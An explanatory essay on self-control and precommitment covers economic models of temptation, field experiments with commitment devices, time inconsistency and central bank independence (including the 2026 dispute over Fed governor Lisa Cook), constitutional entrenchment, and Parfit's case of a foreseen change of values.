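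Bénabou and Tirole argue that today's choice is evidence about tomorrow's because people don't know how strong their will is and can't accurately remember how a past temptation felt, so they judge themselves by what they did. Their model has two periods, which we can think of as two days. Each morning you either indulge or try to abstain. If you try, you face a craving in the afternoon and either hold out or give in.

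Suppose that indulging in the morning is worth 2, but feels like 4 because it is immediate. Trying and giving in is worth 3, and trying and holding out is worth 9 minus 4 for the craving. In the morning you will try only if you think you have at least an even chance of holding out. If your will is weak, with a β of 0.6, the craving will feel like 6.7 in the afternoon, which is more than the 6 you would gain by holding out, so on the second day you will give in. On the first day, though, you would learn from giving in that your will is weak. You wouldn't even try the next morning, and would get 2 that day instead of 3. Avoiding this loss raises the gain from holding out on the first day to 7, so you will hold out, provided you began with enough confidence in yourself.

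The model implies that if strict parents make a child hold out on the first day, she learns nothing about her own will and may be less likely to test it when she is free to choose. It also implies that a person may be so afraid of appearing weak to himself that he keeps to a rule when it does him no good. Bénabou and Tirole give workaholism and miserliness as examples. They also cite an experiment in which participants chose a prize to receive if they won a draw. About a quarter chose a luxury such as a massage over at least its value in cash, explaining that they would otherwise have spent the money on things like rent. But Bénabou and Tirole acknowledge that no study had directly tested whether people keep rules to protect their opinion of themselves.

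### One self with a cost, or a planner and a doer

In *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer explain self-control without dividing a person into successive selves. They give each option a value, which determines what you would commit to in advance, and a separate strength of temptation. You choose the option with the highest sum of the two. Resisting temptation lowers your utility by the difference between the strongest temptation available and the temptation of what you chose.

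In the television example, one episode is worth 10 to you in the evening and two are worth 2. Suppose the temptation is 1 for stopping after one and 4 for watching two. You stop, because 10 + 1 is more than 2 + 4, but resisting lowers the value of the evening by 3, to 7. The timer has a price of 1 and leaves you nothing to resist, so with it the evening is worth 9. You buy the timer although you would have stopped anyway. If the temptation of two episodes were 12, you would give in without the timer, and the evening would be worth 2.

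Gul and Pesendorfer claim in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (2002) that in finite problems this approach covers all the behaviour that the time-inconsistency models produce, while keeping preferences consistent over time. In their 2001 model, the effort of resisting rises in proportion to the temptation. Noor and Takeoka, in *Uphill self-control* (2010), allow each further unit of resistance to take more effort than the last, which violates independence. Adding an option you don't choose can then change your choice. Suppose fruit has a value of 10 and a temptation of 0, while a small cake has a value of 7 and a temptation of 2. If resisting lowers an option's value by half the square of the difference between its temptation and that of the most tempting option, you choose the fruit, by 8 to 7. When a waiter adds a large cake with a value of 0 and a temptation of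 4, the fruit is worth 2 and the small cake 5, so you take the small cake.

In 1981, Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin divided the person differently, into a planner who cares about the whole of life and a succession of doers who each care only about the present. The planner can limit a doer's options or change its incentives. If overruling a doer lowers the planner's utility by exactly the temptation utility the doer forgoes, the planner makes the same calculation as Gul and Pesendorfer's single self, and no set of choices could show whether a person had a single self or a planner and doers.

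### A team of selves

Gold keeps the momentary selves but also treats the person over time as an agent. She draws on team reasoning, in which members of a group cooperate by asking "What should we do?" and then doing their part. A momentary self can likewise ask what the person should do over time.

In her example, Jo has two days before an exam. Each day of study subtracts 3 from her payoff that day and adds 5 to the value of the exam result. Each day's Jo counts that day's loss double. If the first Jo studies, the second Jo gets 2 from resting and 1 from studying, so she rests. Studying alone would give the first Jo −1, so both rest and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had studied. For Jo as a person, two days of study are worth 10 − 3 − 3 = 4, so two Jos who reason as a team will both study.

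Here team reasoning implies that Jo should study on the first day even if she were sure to rest on the second. Gold finds this implausible, because people don't usually start a diet they expect to abandon. She therefore makes the exam pass or fail, worth 10 if Jo studies on both days and nothing otherwise. If *p* is the chance that the second Jo will also think as part of the team, the first should study only if 4*p* − 3(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > 3/7. Gold thinks many temptations have this structure, since a dieter, for example, wants a result she can notice.

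But the pass-or-fail exam is a weak argument for team reasoning. The conflict arises only because each momentary Jo now cares about nothing but her own day. If each counts her own day double, as before, then once the first Jo has studied, the second prefers to study too, by 1 to −3. The first can predict this, so by ordinary backward induction she studies, and Jo passes.

Gold's other argument is that momentary selves are too short-lived to do what people do. Someone crossing a two-lane street walks to the middle and then to the far side. In the standard model, the first self walks to the middle because it predicts that the second will want to go on, and the second goes on because it wants to be on the far side. Neither self crosses the street. An economist could fairly reply that nobody needs to divide the walk into two periods, since the selves' interests don't conflict. But then the modeller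 decides how long a self lasts, just as in beta-delta discounting the modeller decides how long "now" lasts. The selves mark the points where preferences may change, and the model gives no further reason to think of them as agents.

Thoma has objected that the selves are hard to make sense of. If they belong to one agent, later preferences should replace earlier ones, and if they are separate agents, a plan imposes terms on a later self that never agreed to them. Gold (2021), in *Guard against temptation*, compares the person to a country whose government changes hands. Each government can repeal its predecessor's laws, but it should govern for the whole nation. On this view, giving in is instrumentally rational for a self that reasons as a momentary agent, and resisting is instrumentally rational for one that reasons as the person. Gold accepts that instrumental rationality can't settle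 which way a self should reason, because it takes an agent's ends as given. Her account explains how willpower could work, but showing that a person should use it requires other premises.

### Telling the models apart

One test is to offer the timer to people who always stop after one episode. If their later selves were players in a game, these people would have no reason to pay for it. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, they would have a reason to pay, because the timer spares them the effort of resisting. The test needs people who never give in, because even occasional lapses can be reason enough to buy a timer.

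Another test is to tell people that a choice will come up again. In the simplest temptation-cost model this should make no difference, because the options available today are the same. Kirby and Guastello's result is therefore evidence that people link their choices, but it doesn't show how. Bénabou and Tirole's model predicts that people resist more if they are more likely to remember a lapse, for instance because they keep a record. Gold's account predicts that they resist more if they identify more strongly with the person over time. She cites experiments in which people became more patient after psychologists made them feel more connected to their future selves. But they could also have become more patient because they cared more about those selves, which an ordinary discount rate would capture.

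Ainslie argues that a good theory must explain how people resist a temptation while paying full attention to it. He thinks that true hyperbolic discounting can explain this and that the beta-delta function has difficulty doing so. He accepts the drawback that knowing a person's prior incentives would no longer be enough to predict her choice uniquely.

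## Do people want commitment devices, and do the devices work?

If the models are right, sophisticated planners with present bias will pay for commitment, while naive planners and people whose rankings of their options never change will not. Economists have tested this by offering people real commitment devices, such as locked savings accounts and contracts that cost them money if they smoke.

Researchers can easily count how many people accept a commitment device, and a randomised experiment can show whether it changes what they do. It is much harder to tell whether the device makes them better off, because someone who saves more may have gone without medicine to do it, and someone who misses a target may lose the money they staked on it.

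### Locked savings

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. The bank then offered 710 of them, chosen at random, a new account. Clients picked a date or an amount and could not withdraw anything before reaching it, except in emergencies such as a hospital bill. The account paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary one and its only added benefit was the restriction, yet 202 people, or 28 percent, opened one.

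The survey included hypothetical choices, such as between 200 pesos now and 300 in a month, and between 200 pesos in six months and 300 in seven. About 27 percent of people were less patient about the near pair than about the distant one. Women who answered this way were more likely than other women to open the account. The difference among men was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Another 20 percent were more patient about the near pair, and this had no bearing on whether they opened an account. Answers to similar questions about rice and ice cream did not predict who would open one, although ice cream is presumably more tempting than cash.

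A year later, the balances of clients assigned to the offer had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than those of a control group, a difference equal to about 81 percent of what clients had held in the bank beforehand. This average includes clients who declined the account. If the offer affected only those who accepted, they saved about 1,715 pesos more on average. According to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, about half of the account holders had deposited money by then.

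The offer came with a home visit from a salesperson, which might have encouraged saving by itself. The bank therefore sent salespeople to another group of clients with the same script but no locked account to sell. Clients offered the account did not save significantly more on average than this group, but they were 6.4 percentage points more likely to have increased their savings by over a fifth, a measure that a few very large balances cannot distort. So the account itself probably helped, but its effect is less certain than the 81 percent figure suggests.

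People may also want a locked account for reasons other than present bias. Even someone with consistent preferences might value keeping money away from a spouse, or from relatives who ask for loans. Ashraf and colleagues call the effect on welfare ambiguous, because clients gave up access to money they might have needed.

### Staking money on a result

A contract to stop smoking is harder to explain as a way of hiding money from relatives. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman 2010) describes an experiment in which marketers from the same bank approached 2,000 smokers in the street and offered 781 of them a contract. A smoker who signed deposited at least 50 pesos, could add more every week, and took a urine test for nicotine after six months. The bank returned the money without interest if the smoker passed and gave it to charity if the smoker failed.

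Only 83 of these smokers, or 11 percent, signed, although almost three quarters had said they wanted to stop at some point. Those who signed were more likely to avoid places that made them want to smoke, as you would expect of sophisticated planners, though this link weakened when the researchers controlled for other characteristics. The average client staked about 550 pesos, roughly the price of six months of cigarettes.

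Clients knew when the six-month test was coming and could pass it by not smoking for a few days. The researchers therefore put more weight on a surprise test at twelve months, when nobody had a deposit at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass that test than the control group, an increase of about a third. The range depends on how the researchers counted people who missed the test.

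It isn't clear that the deposits caused this increase. In the largest of the three rounds of recruitment, 11.5 percent of the smokers offered the contract passed the test at twelve months, against 8.5 percent of the control group, counting everyone who missed the test as a smoker. But 10.7 percent of those who declined the contract also passed. Since fewer than one in ten signed, about two thirds of the gap came from people who had deposited nothing. Giné and colleagues suggest that hearing about the contract may have made quitting seem more attractive or more feasible. In groups of this size, the difference could also be due to chance. Most of those who signed also had weekly visits from a deposit collector, and *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, a summary by the poverty research network J-PAL, notes that nobody knows how much of the effect came from these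 visits.

In a 2015 experiment, the economists Heather Royer, Mark Stehr and Justin Sydnor paid employees of a large American company to use its gym for four weeks. The payments alone had little lasting effect. When employees could also stake their own money on continuing to go, attendance remained higher, and the difference was still detectable several years later.

Students can bind themselves without staking money by choosing their own deadlines. Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch (2002) let 51 business students set binding deadlines for their coursework, and 37 chose deadlines earlier than they had to. A student with no self-control problem would gain nothing from an early deadline, since they could hand in work early without one. In a separate task, students were hired to proofread texts over three weeks, and those who could set intermediate deadlines did better than those with only a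 final deadline. But the deadlines they chose were not always the best ones.

In a later experiment, Burger, Charness and Lynham (2009) paid students to study and found, contrary to the earlier result, that imposing deadlines on some of them lowered their performance. But these students could not choose whether to have a deadline, so the experiment shows only that deadlines can do harm and provides little evidence about people who ask for them.

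### Choosing to be paid less

People may accept a free commitment device casually. Choosing what economists call a dominated contract, which sometimes pays less than another on offer and never pays more, is better evidence that they want commitment.

*Self-Control at Work* (Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan 2015) reports a 13-month experiment at an Indian data-entry firm. The experiment involved 102 employees, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Commitment Contracts on Workplace Productivity in India*. The firm paid workers for each field they entered accurately. On randomly chosen days, it let them set a target. Workers who reached their target earned the usual rate, and those who fell short earned half that rate on everything they entered that day. A target of zero left their pay unchanged, yet workers chose a positive target 36 percent of the time. Those who accepted a target produced about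 6 percent more, the same gain an 18 percent increase in the pay rate would have achieved.

The firm paid wages weekly, and the researchers randomly assigned workers to different paydays. Output was 8 percent higher on paydays than at the start of the weekly pay cycle. A constant discount rate could explain this only if workers discounted their pay by 4 percent a day. Workers whose output rose more than average towards payday were 49 percent more likely to choose targets, and targets increased their output by 28 percent. Their answers to questions about sums of money at different dates predicted neither pattern well.

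If workers want to constrain a later self, they should be keener on targets the evening before than on the morning of the work, but they were about equally keen at both times. Kaur and colleagues suggest that targets were less risky in the morning because workers knew more about the day by then, such as how fast the network was running. On days with little such uncertainty, workers did choose targets more often the evening before. The researchers looked for this explanation only after seeing the result, so it needs a separate test.

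The clearest evidence that people will pay for commitment comes from Chennai. Schilbach (2019), in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, recruited 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers, who visited an office every evening for three weeks and took a breath test. Some of them could choose between two kinds of payment for the following week. One was 60 rupees if they had been drinking and 120 if they were sober. The other was a fixed payment, set at 90, 120 or 150 rupees.

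A man who prefers the contract to 90 rupees may simply expect to be sober on most evenings. About half of the men preferred it to 120 rupees, a choice that could lose them money but never gain them any. About a third preferred it even to 150 rupees, giving up at least 30 rupees on every visit, roughly a tenth of their daily income, even if they always came sober.

Schilbach also gave the sobriety contract to a random group of men without asking them to choose. The contract increased how often they came to the office sober by 13 percentage points, or about a third. But they drank and spent about as much on alcohol as before, because they mostly postponed their drinking until after the visit. Their work and earnings did not change significantly. They saved over 50 percent more in a savings box at the office. A lock on the box also increased savings for men without the contract, but not for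 men with it. Schilbach concludes that drinking causes some of the self-control problems that a locked box helps with.

Demand in Chennai may be unusually high because Schilbach recruited only men who drank between about three and nine standard drinks a day, and they tried the contract for three days before deciding whether to take it.

### Why few people pay

Elsewhere, demand mostly disappears when people have to pay for commitment. When students in the Berkeley experiment scheduled tedious tasks, more than half accepted a restriction on their later choices if it was free, but only 9 percent did if it cost 25 cents. Schilbach cites several other studies in which people would pay little for commitment on average. He notes one exception, a study in which most of the Kenyan dairy farmers sampled accepted a 15 percent lower price for their milk in exchange for less frequent payments.

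Laibson argued in a 2015 article on this puzzle that present bias by itself does not create much demand for commitment. A person must also foresee the problem, lose little by giving up flexibility, and pay little for the device. The timer example shows how these conditions combine. Suppose one episode is worth 10 to you in the evening and two are worth 2, and you give in half the time. There is also a one in ten chance that your employer cancels tomorrow's work, in which case two episodes would be worth 12. Without the timer, starting is worth 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.6 to you. With the timer you get 10, so you should pay up to 3.4 for it. If you wrongly believe that you will give in only one time in ten, you expect 9.48 without the timer and will pay at most 0.52, so you would refuse a timer that cost 1 even though you know you sometimes give in.

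Present bias also makes a commitment device less attractive if you pay today for a benefit that comes later. With a β of 0.7, you would pay at most 70 cents now for help worth a dollar to you next month.

People may also have enough commitment already. Mortgages and pension plans commit their holders to saving, and Ashraf and colleagues mention taxpayers who let the government withhold too much during the year. Kaur and colleagues argue that employers have reason to provide commitment because they lose money when employees slack. Fixed hours and the threat of dismissal may commit employees to working, as a target did for the data-entry workers. If these existing arrangements are enough, low demand for a new device is weak evidence of how much people value commitment overall.

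### Buyers who lose their stake

For *When Commitment Fails* (2020), Anett John offered low-income people in the Philippines a savings account with regular instalments and a penalty for missed payments that each client chose. The offer increased bank savings considerably on average, but 55 percent of the clients defaulted. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's summary of the experiment, also titled *When Commitment Fails*, 27 percent of people accepted the instalment account, while 42 percent accepted a simpler one that only restricted withdrawals.

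John found that the people who seemed most aware of their present bias were less likely to accept the account, and less likely to default. The simple prediction is that they would be the most likely to accept it. Her explanation is that many clients were partially sophisticated. They expected to be tempted but underestimated how much, and so chose penalties that were too low.

A penalty that is too low can leave you worse off than no penalty. In the television example, only a penalty above 2 would stop you after the first episode. Suppose that in the evening you underestimate the temptation and think a penalty above 1 is enough. You promise to give away something worth 1.5 to you if you watch a second episode. That isn't enough to stop you, so you watch the episode and give the thing away. You end with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 by your evening ranking. A naive planner, who would never have made the promise,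 gets 2.

Among the smokers, too, 66 percent of those who signed failed the test after six months. They lost an average of 277 pesos, about $5.50, while successful clients had staked and got back an average of 1,080 pesos. Giné and colleagues argue that the losses were small because people who were going to fail stopped making deposits, and some of them may have smoked less in the meantime. In total, the 56 clients who failed lost about $310. If the lowest estimate of the effect is right, the offer produced about 27 additional non-smokers, at a cost to clients of less than $12 per additional non-smoker. That would be a very good result overall, but the money came from clients who had not stopped smoking.

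*Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), by the economist Mariana Carrera and her colleagues, casts doubt on whether people who accept commitment contracts actually want commitment. The researchers offered gym members contracts that penalised them for going too seldom and others that penalised them for going too often. About half of those who accepted a contract to exercise more also accepted one to exercise less, which present bias can hardly explain. Some people may have misjudged what an unfamiliar contract was worth to them, or accepted whatever the researchers offered. Making people more aware of their own inconsistency reduced demand for the contracts, when it should have increased it. The contracts to exercise more did increase attendance, but the researchers estimated that offering them made people worse off on average, and that paying people for each visit would have achieved the same increase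 more efficiently.

This doubt applies most strongly to experiments in which people accept a contract once and for free, and less to the data-entry workers. If they had chosen targets by mistake, the link between their choices and their self-control problems should not have strengthened with experience, but it did. After two months, workers whose output rose most towards payday were 20 percentage points more likely than the others to choose a target. Schilbach could not run the same check because he did not offer his drivers a contract to drink more. But a tenth of a day's income is a lot to give up by mistake or out of politeness, and the drivers made the same choice again the following week.

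Some commitment devices carry no risk of losing money. In an experiment in Malawi published in 2025, Laura Derksen and colleagues offered HIV tests to men at high risk of infection. Most of the men who staked money on getting tested lost it. An ordinary appointment, with no penalty for missing it, more than doubled the share who got tested, and the effect was concentrated among men who had wanted commitment.

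## Why do governments and constitutions restrict their own later choices?

A person uses a commitment device because they expect to want something else later. A government can need one even if its aims never change, because people act on their predictions of what it will do. The announcement that produces the best behaviour may describe a policy that is no longer worth carrying out once people have acted on it. Economists call this the time inconsistency of optimal policy, and the classic statement of it is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977).

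### Floods, patents and savings

One of Kydland and Prescott's examples is a flood plain. Suppose that living there would be worth 100 to the settlers in total, that floods would cost 200, and that levees to prevent them would cost taxpayers 150. The country does best if nobody settles there. But once people have built houses, levees leave the country 50 worse off than an empty plain would, and leaving the houses unprotected leaves it 100 worse off, so the government builds the levees. Settlers who foresee this move in. If the government could bind itself never to build levees, nobody would settle. They note that a law against building houses on the plain would also work.

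Patents raise the same difficulty. Once someone has invented a product, it is most efficient to let anyone make it, but inventors who expected this would have little reason to invest. Few people would propose cancelling each patent once the invention exists. Instead, economists ask how long patents should last, which means comparing rules by their effects on inventors. Kydland and Prescott wanted economists to think about inflation and taxes in the same way.

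*Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2004) sets out a simple example from taxation. A government that can fix its tax rates in advance will tax capital moderately, so as not to discourage saving. Once people have saved, a tax on their capital can no longer discourage that saving, whereas a tax on wages still discourages work. A government that is free to change its rates at that point will therefore take all the income from capital before it taxes wages. People who foresee this save nothing, and the government has to raise all its revenue from wages.

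In all these examples, the policy can affect less when the government acts than when it plans. When planning, the government considers how the policy will influence what people do beforehand, but by the time it acts, they have already done it. Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if it is the best choice in each period, given what has already happened and that the government will choose later policies in the same way. A sophisticated planner would choose this policy, but it can be worse than one fixed in advance.

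### A model of inflation

Kydland and Prescott's main example was inflation. In *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, Barro and Gordon (1981) developed that example into the model economists still teach. This model uses unemployment, but it works the same way with output.

Workers and firms agree wages for the year based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than that, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, so firms hire more people and produce more. The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level, and in the simplest version it equals inflation minus expected inflation. The government dislikes inflation, and it would like output to be 2 percent above normal because taxes and unemployment benefits keep employment lower than is good for the country. Its loss each year is

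inflation² + 0.5 × (output gap − 2)².

If a binding rule holds inflation at zero, people expect zero inflation, the output gap is zero, and the loss is 0.5 × 4 = 2.

Now suppose people expect zero inflation but the government is free to choose the rate. A little inflation reduces the loss, because the first small amount does almost no harm and raises output. The loss is smallest when inflation is two thirds of a percent, which puts output two thirds of a percent above normal. The loss is then 0.44 + 0.89 = 1.33.

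But people who understand the government's aims will stop expecting zero inflation. If they expect two thirds of a percent, the government's best choice is about 0.89, and if they expect 0.89, it is about 0.96. The process ends at 1 percent, where the government would lose as much as it gained from further inflation. People expect 1 percent and get 1 percent, so output is no higher than under the rule, and the loss is 1 + 2 = 3.

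The government would prefer to return to zero inflation, but it can't do so alone. If it chose zero while people expected 1 percent, output would fall 1 percent below normal and the loss would be 4.5. Nobody in the model is foolish or selfish, and the government wants what its citizens want. The Academy presents this as an explanation of why inflation stayed high in the 1970s despite governments' repeated promises to bring it down.

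The result depends on the 2 in the formula, because a government that aimed for normal output would have no reason to create surprise inflation, so inflation would be zero without any rule.

### Rules, bankers and reputation

Under discretionary policy, a government chooses whatever is best at the time. Kydland and Prescott preferred simple rules because any departure from them is obvious, and they suggested that Congress could pass rules for monetary and fiscal policy that took effect only after two years. With that delay, Congress couldn't use inflation to surprise people who had already agreed on their wages.

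A binding rule also prevents the government from responding to unexpected events. Suppose that, after people have agreed wages, output rises or falls by 3 percent with equal probability, and that the central bank sees which has happened before it chooses inflation. If it has discretion, it allows 2 percent inflation in a bad year, which limits the fall in output to 2 percent, and chooses zero inflation in a good year. Under a fixed rule of zero inflation, output falls by the full 3 percent in a bad year.

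A rule can also set different responses to different circumstances. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, which uses flood relief as its example, distinguishes this kind of rule from one that forbids relief in all circumstances. In the model, the best rule that varies with circumstances allows 1 percent inflation in a bad year and requires prices to fall 1 percent in a good year.

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed a compromise between a rule and discretion. He argued that society can gain by handing monetary policy to someone who dislikes inflation more than society does. A central banker who gives inflation twice its proper weight in the formula above chooses inflation of half a percent on average. In a bad year, this banker allows 1.1 percent inflation, and output falls by 2.4 percent.

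| Arrangement | Average inflation | Loss without shocks | Average loss with shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that adjusts to shocks | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Banker with double weight on inflation | 0.5 | 2.25 | 5.49 |
| Discretion | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Zero inflation whatever happens | 0 | 2 | 6.5 |

With shocks of this size, the inflexible rule is worse than no rule, and so is a banker who cares only about inflation, since that banker would behave the same way. Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite extra weight. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* describes a better arrangement, in which the bank shares society's priorities but targets a lower inflation rate than society wants. If the bank in the model aims for −1 percent, inflation averages zero and the loss is 5, the same as under the best rule. This result depends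 on shocks having no lasting effect on output, and on politicians letting the bank pursue a target that nobody wants it to hit.

Reputation might make legal arrangements unnecessary. In Barro and Gordon's *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983), people trust the government's promise if it behaved as they expected the year before. If it did not, they expect the discretionary rate for a year and then trust it again. With the numbers above, breaking a promise of zero inflation reduces this year's loss by 0.67 and increases next year's by 1. The government will therefore keep its promise if it gives next year's losses at least two thirds the weight of this year's. If it gives them only half the weight, the lowest inflation rate it can credibly promise is one seventh of a percent. In Barro and Gordon's own example, the benefit of a surprise rises in proportion to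 its size, and zero inflation is never quite credible with a one-year punishment.

Bénabou and Tirole's objection to personal rules also applies to the threat of withheld trust, since the model does not determine how long people withhold it. Rogoff points out in *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems* that such models usually have an equilibrium in which the government never acquires a reputation.

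The economist Bennett McCallum doubted that central banks need any of these remedies. In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), he argues that a bank with no means of binding itself can still avoid the inflation bias, because responding to booms and recessions does not require a high average rate of inflation. McCallum's banker is much like a resolute planner, who resists the temptation to inflate after seeing that giving in every year brings no benefit. But the public has to believe that the banker will resist, and in Barro and Gordon's model the bank always does better by creating a little inflation once people have set their expectations.

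His other argument is that contracts between governments and central banks only move the problem, since a government tempted to cause surprise inflation is also tempted not to enforce the contract. Rogoff took a similar objection seriously and answered that legislation takes time and that surprise inflation helps some people at the expense of others. Lenders, for instance, lose from it, so their representatives will use every opportunity to delay a law that overrules the bank. By the time the law passes, the people it was meant to surprise have had time to adjust.

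### Do independent central banks have lower inflation?

From the early 1990s many countries gave their central banks more independence and made price stability the main goal. According to the Academy, the reforms in New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom drew extensively on this research, as did the design of the European Central Bank. The Academy also cites early studies, such as Alesina and Summers (1993), to support the claim that independence lowers inflation without raising average unemployment. In these comparisons of rich countries, inflation was lower where central banks were more independent.

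A correlation of this kind is weak evidence that independence was the cause. Voters who hate inflation may both demand an independent bank and punish any government that lets prices rise. Rogoff mentions that memories of hyperinflation may help keep German inflation expectations low, and a country with such memories might have had low inflation under almost any central bank law. Forder (2022), in *The fallacies of central bank independence*, also describes the reforms as an extraordinarily rapid global revolution, in effect complete by the Bank of England Act of 1998. When so many countries change their laws within a few years, it is difficult to separate the effect of the laws from other changes at the time.

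Researchers have also often measured central bank independence by what a country's laws require, although a governor with a secure legal position may still do what the finance minister asks. Carola Binder instead looked for reports of political pressure. She found that about a tenth of central banks face it on average, and that inflation is higher and more persistent where they do. Her measure is closer to what the theory is about, but governments may also put more pressure on central banks when the economy is already in trouble.

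In the model, independence alone changes nothing, because an independent banker who shares the government's aims will choose 1 percent, as the government would. The laws matter only if they also bring in people with different aims or longer horizons.

### The dispute over the Federal Reserve

Rogoff suggested long terms of office as a way to lengthen a central bank's horizon. Governors of the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 President Donald Trump tried to remove Governor Lisa Cook over allegations of mortgage fraud. She denies the allegations and calls them a pretext for removing her over interest rates. According to the Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026), no president had removed a Fed official since Congress created the bank in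 1913.

The Supreme Court had already treated the Fed as a special case. In May 2025 it let Trump dismiss members of two other agencies while their lawsuits continued, but said the order did not affect the Fed, which it called a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" (Los Angeles Times, *Supreme Court upholds for now Trump's firing of two independent agency officials*, 2025).

On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 5–4 that Cook could stay in office while she contests her dismissal. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that allowing Trump to remove her immediately, without notice or later court review, would turn for-cause protection into "little more than at-will employment". AP's *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* (2026) reports that on the same day the Court overturned a 1935 precedent and allowed presidents to dismiss the heads of other independent agencies at will.

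The ruling on Cook is interim. Mueller (2026), in *Supreme Court says Trump can't fire Fed governor*, notes that the justices did not decide whether mortgage fraud, if proved, would be sufficient cause, so the lower courts still have to decide how much the words "for cause" protect. Trump responded that he would take "appropriate action immediately". If an accusation unconnected with the job is enough, a president who wants lower interest rates needs only to find one, and governors' long terms do little to keep the bank's promises credible. Roberts wrote that any change in the Fed's protection must come from Congress, so Congress could still remove it, the possibility McCallum had in mind.

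### Constitutions

A constitutional amendment is harder to undo than a statute. Rogoff considered one for monetary policy but thought it too inflexible, because nobody can foresee every kind of shock and a vague emergency clause invites abuse. He also doubted that a constitution works differently from a reputation. He found it plausible that people obey a constitution because they believe abandoning it would lead to something uncertain and probably bad.

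In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, Elster treated a constitution as a way for a society to bind itself, as Ulysses did, and noted the paradox that each generation wants to bind the next without being bound by the last. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he withdrew much of the comparison. Ulysses binds only himself, but the framers of a constitution are often trying to bind other people, such as political opponents or later generations. A party that expects to lose the next election, for instance, has a reason to put its favourite policies beyond the reach of a simple majority.

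The political theorist Stephen Holmes defended constitutional limits in a 1988 essay on precommitment and democracy, answering Thomas Jefferson and Thomas Paine, who had held that the dead have no right to govern the living. Holmes compares constitutional rules to the rules of grammar, which restrict how people say things but also make it possible to say them. A majority can't decide anything until there are rules about who votes, when they vote and what counts as winning, and a generation that inherits those rules can spend its time on other questions. Protecting free speech and regular elections also stops today's majority from making its decisions impossible to correct. This is a good defence of rules about procedure, but it gives much less support to a clause that fixes a tax rate or a spending limit, since voters can govern themselves without one.

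Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, objected in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that constitutional rights are rarely a society's precaution against a known weakness. Citizens disagree about what rights people have, and a bill of rights makes one side's answer hard to change. Suppose 70 percent of voters adopt a clause that only a two-thirds majority can repeal. A generation later, 60 percent want to repeal it and can't. Half of them may belong to the 30 percent who opposed it from the start and so never bound themselves. The others may have changed their minds for good reasons.

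Waldron compares such a society to a woman torn between religious views who, on a day when she feels sure of her faith, locks up her theological books and gives a friend the keys. When she later asks for the keys, it is far from clear that the friend should refuse, whereas the sailors were plainly right to ignore Ulysses. The comparison does not rule out clauses that guard against real lapses in judgment, such as a ban on detention without trial. People might support such a ban in calm times because they know how they behave in a panic, though voters may disagree about which cases are panics.

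His objection also applies to central banks. In Kydland and Prescott's examples all citizens are alike, so binding the government benefits everyone and overrules nobody. In practice, inflation transfers wealth from lenders to borrowers, so a rule against it settles a conflict between these groups as well as solving a credibility problem.

Constitutions often do not bind anyone for long. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) estimates that half of the national constitutions written since 1789 end within nineteen years. By coincidence, Jefferson had proposed in 1789 that every constitution should lapse after nineteen years, a figure he calculated from mortality tables. Constitutions that were easier to amend tended to last longer. Countries can replace a constitution they find too rigid, so making a clause harder to change does not always make it last.

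## Whose values should decide when a person expects to change?

A person who plans to watch one episode and watches two will wish the next morning that she had stopped. A timer would enforce a preference that she held in the evening and holds again in the morning. Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) describes a different case, in which Fernando is deciding whether to commit part of his pension to charity. If he signs up now, his pension scheme will donate a tenth of his pension, and he can never withdraw. He wants to sign, but he expects that by the time he retires he will care more about leaving money to his children, and he doesn't expect to change back. He would be binding a later self who disagrees with him, as a generation does when it entrenches a constitutional clause that later generations oppose.

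Pettigrew thinks that a lapse involves no change of values. He imagines Bill, a lifelong atheist proud of facing death without religion, who becomes so frightened on his deathbed that he asks for a priest. Brenda, another atheist, converts while looking at Michelangelo's *Pietà*, is fatally injured in a car crash on the way home, and also asks for a priest. Most people would be more comfortable with Brenda's request than with Bill's. Pettigrew explains this by saying that Bill still has his old values but fear stops him from acting on them, whereas Brenda has new ones. This seems right, but the distinction is hard to apply at the bedside, because Bill may insist that he has changed, and neither of them will live long enough for later regret to settle whether their values changed.

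Being glad afterwards doesn't show that a choice was right, either. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Deborah, has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. She will love whichever child she has and be glad she didn't have the other. Since she would be glad either way, her later gladness can't justify conceiving now, and her present preference for waiting should decide.

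### Land for the peasants

The best-known case of a foreseen change of values comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit vast estates in a few years. He wants the peasants to have the land but suspects that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her to regard the man who asks as a "corrupted later self". In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

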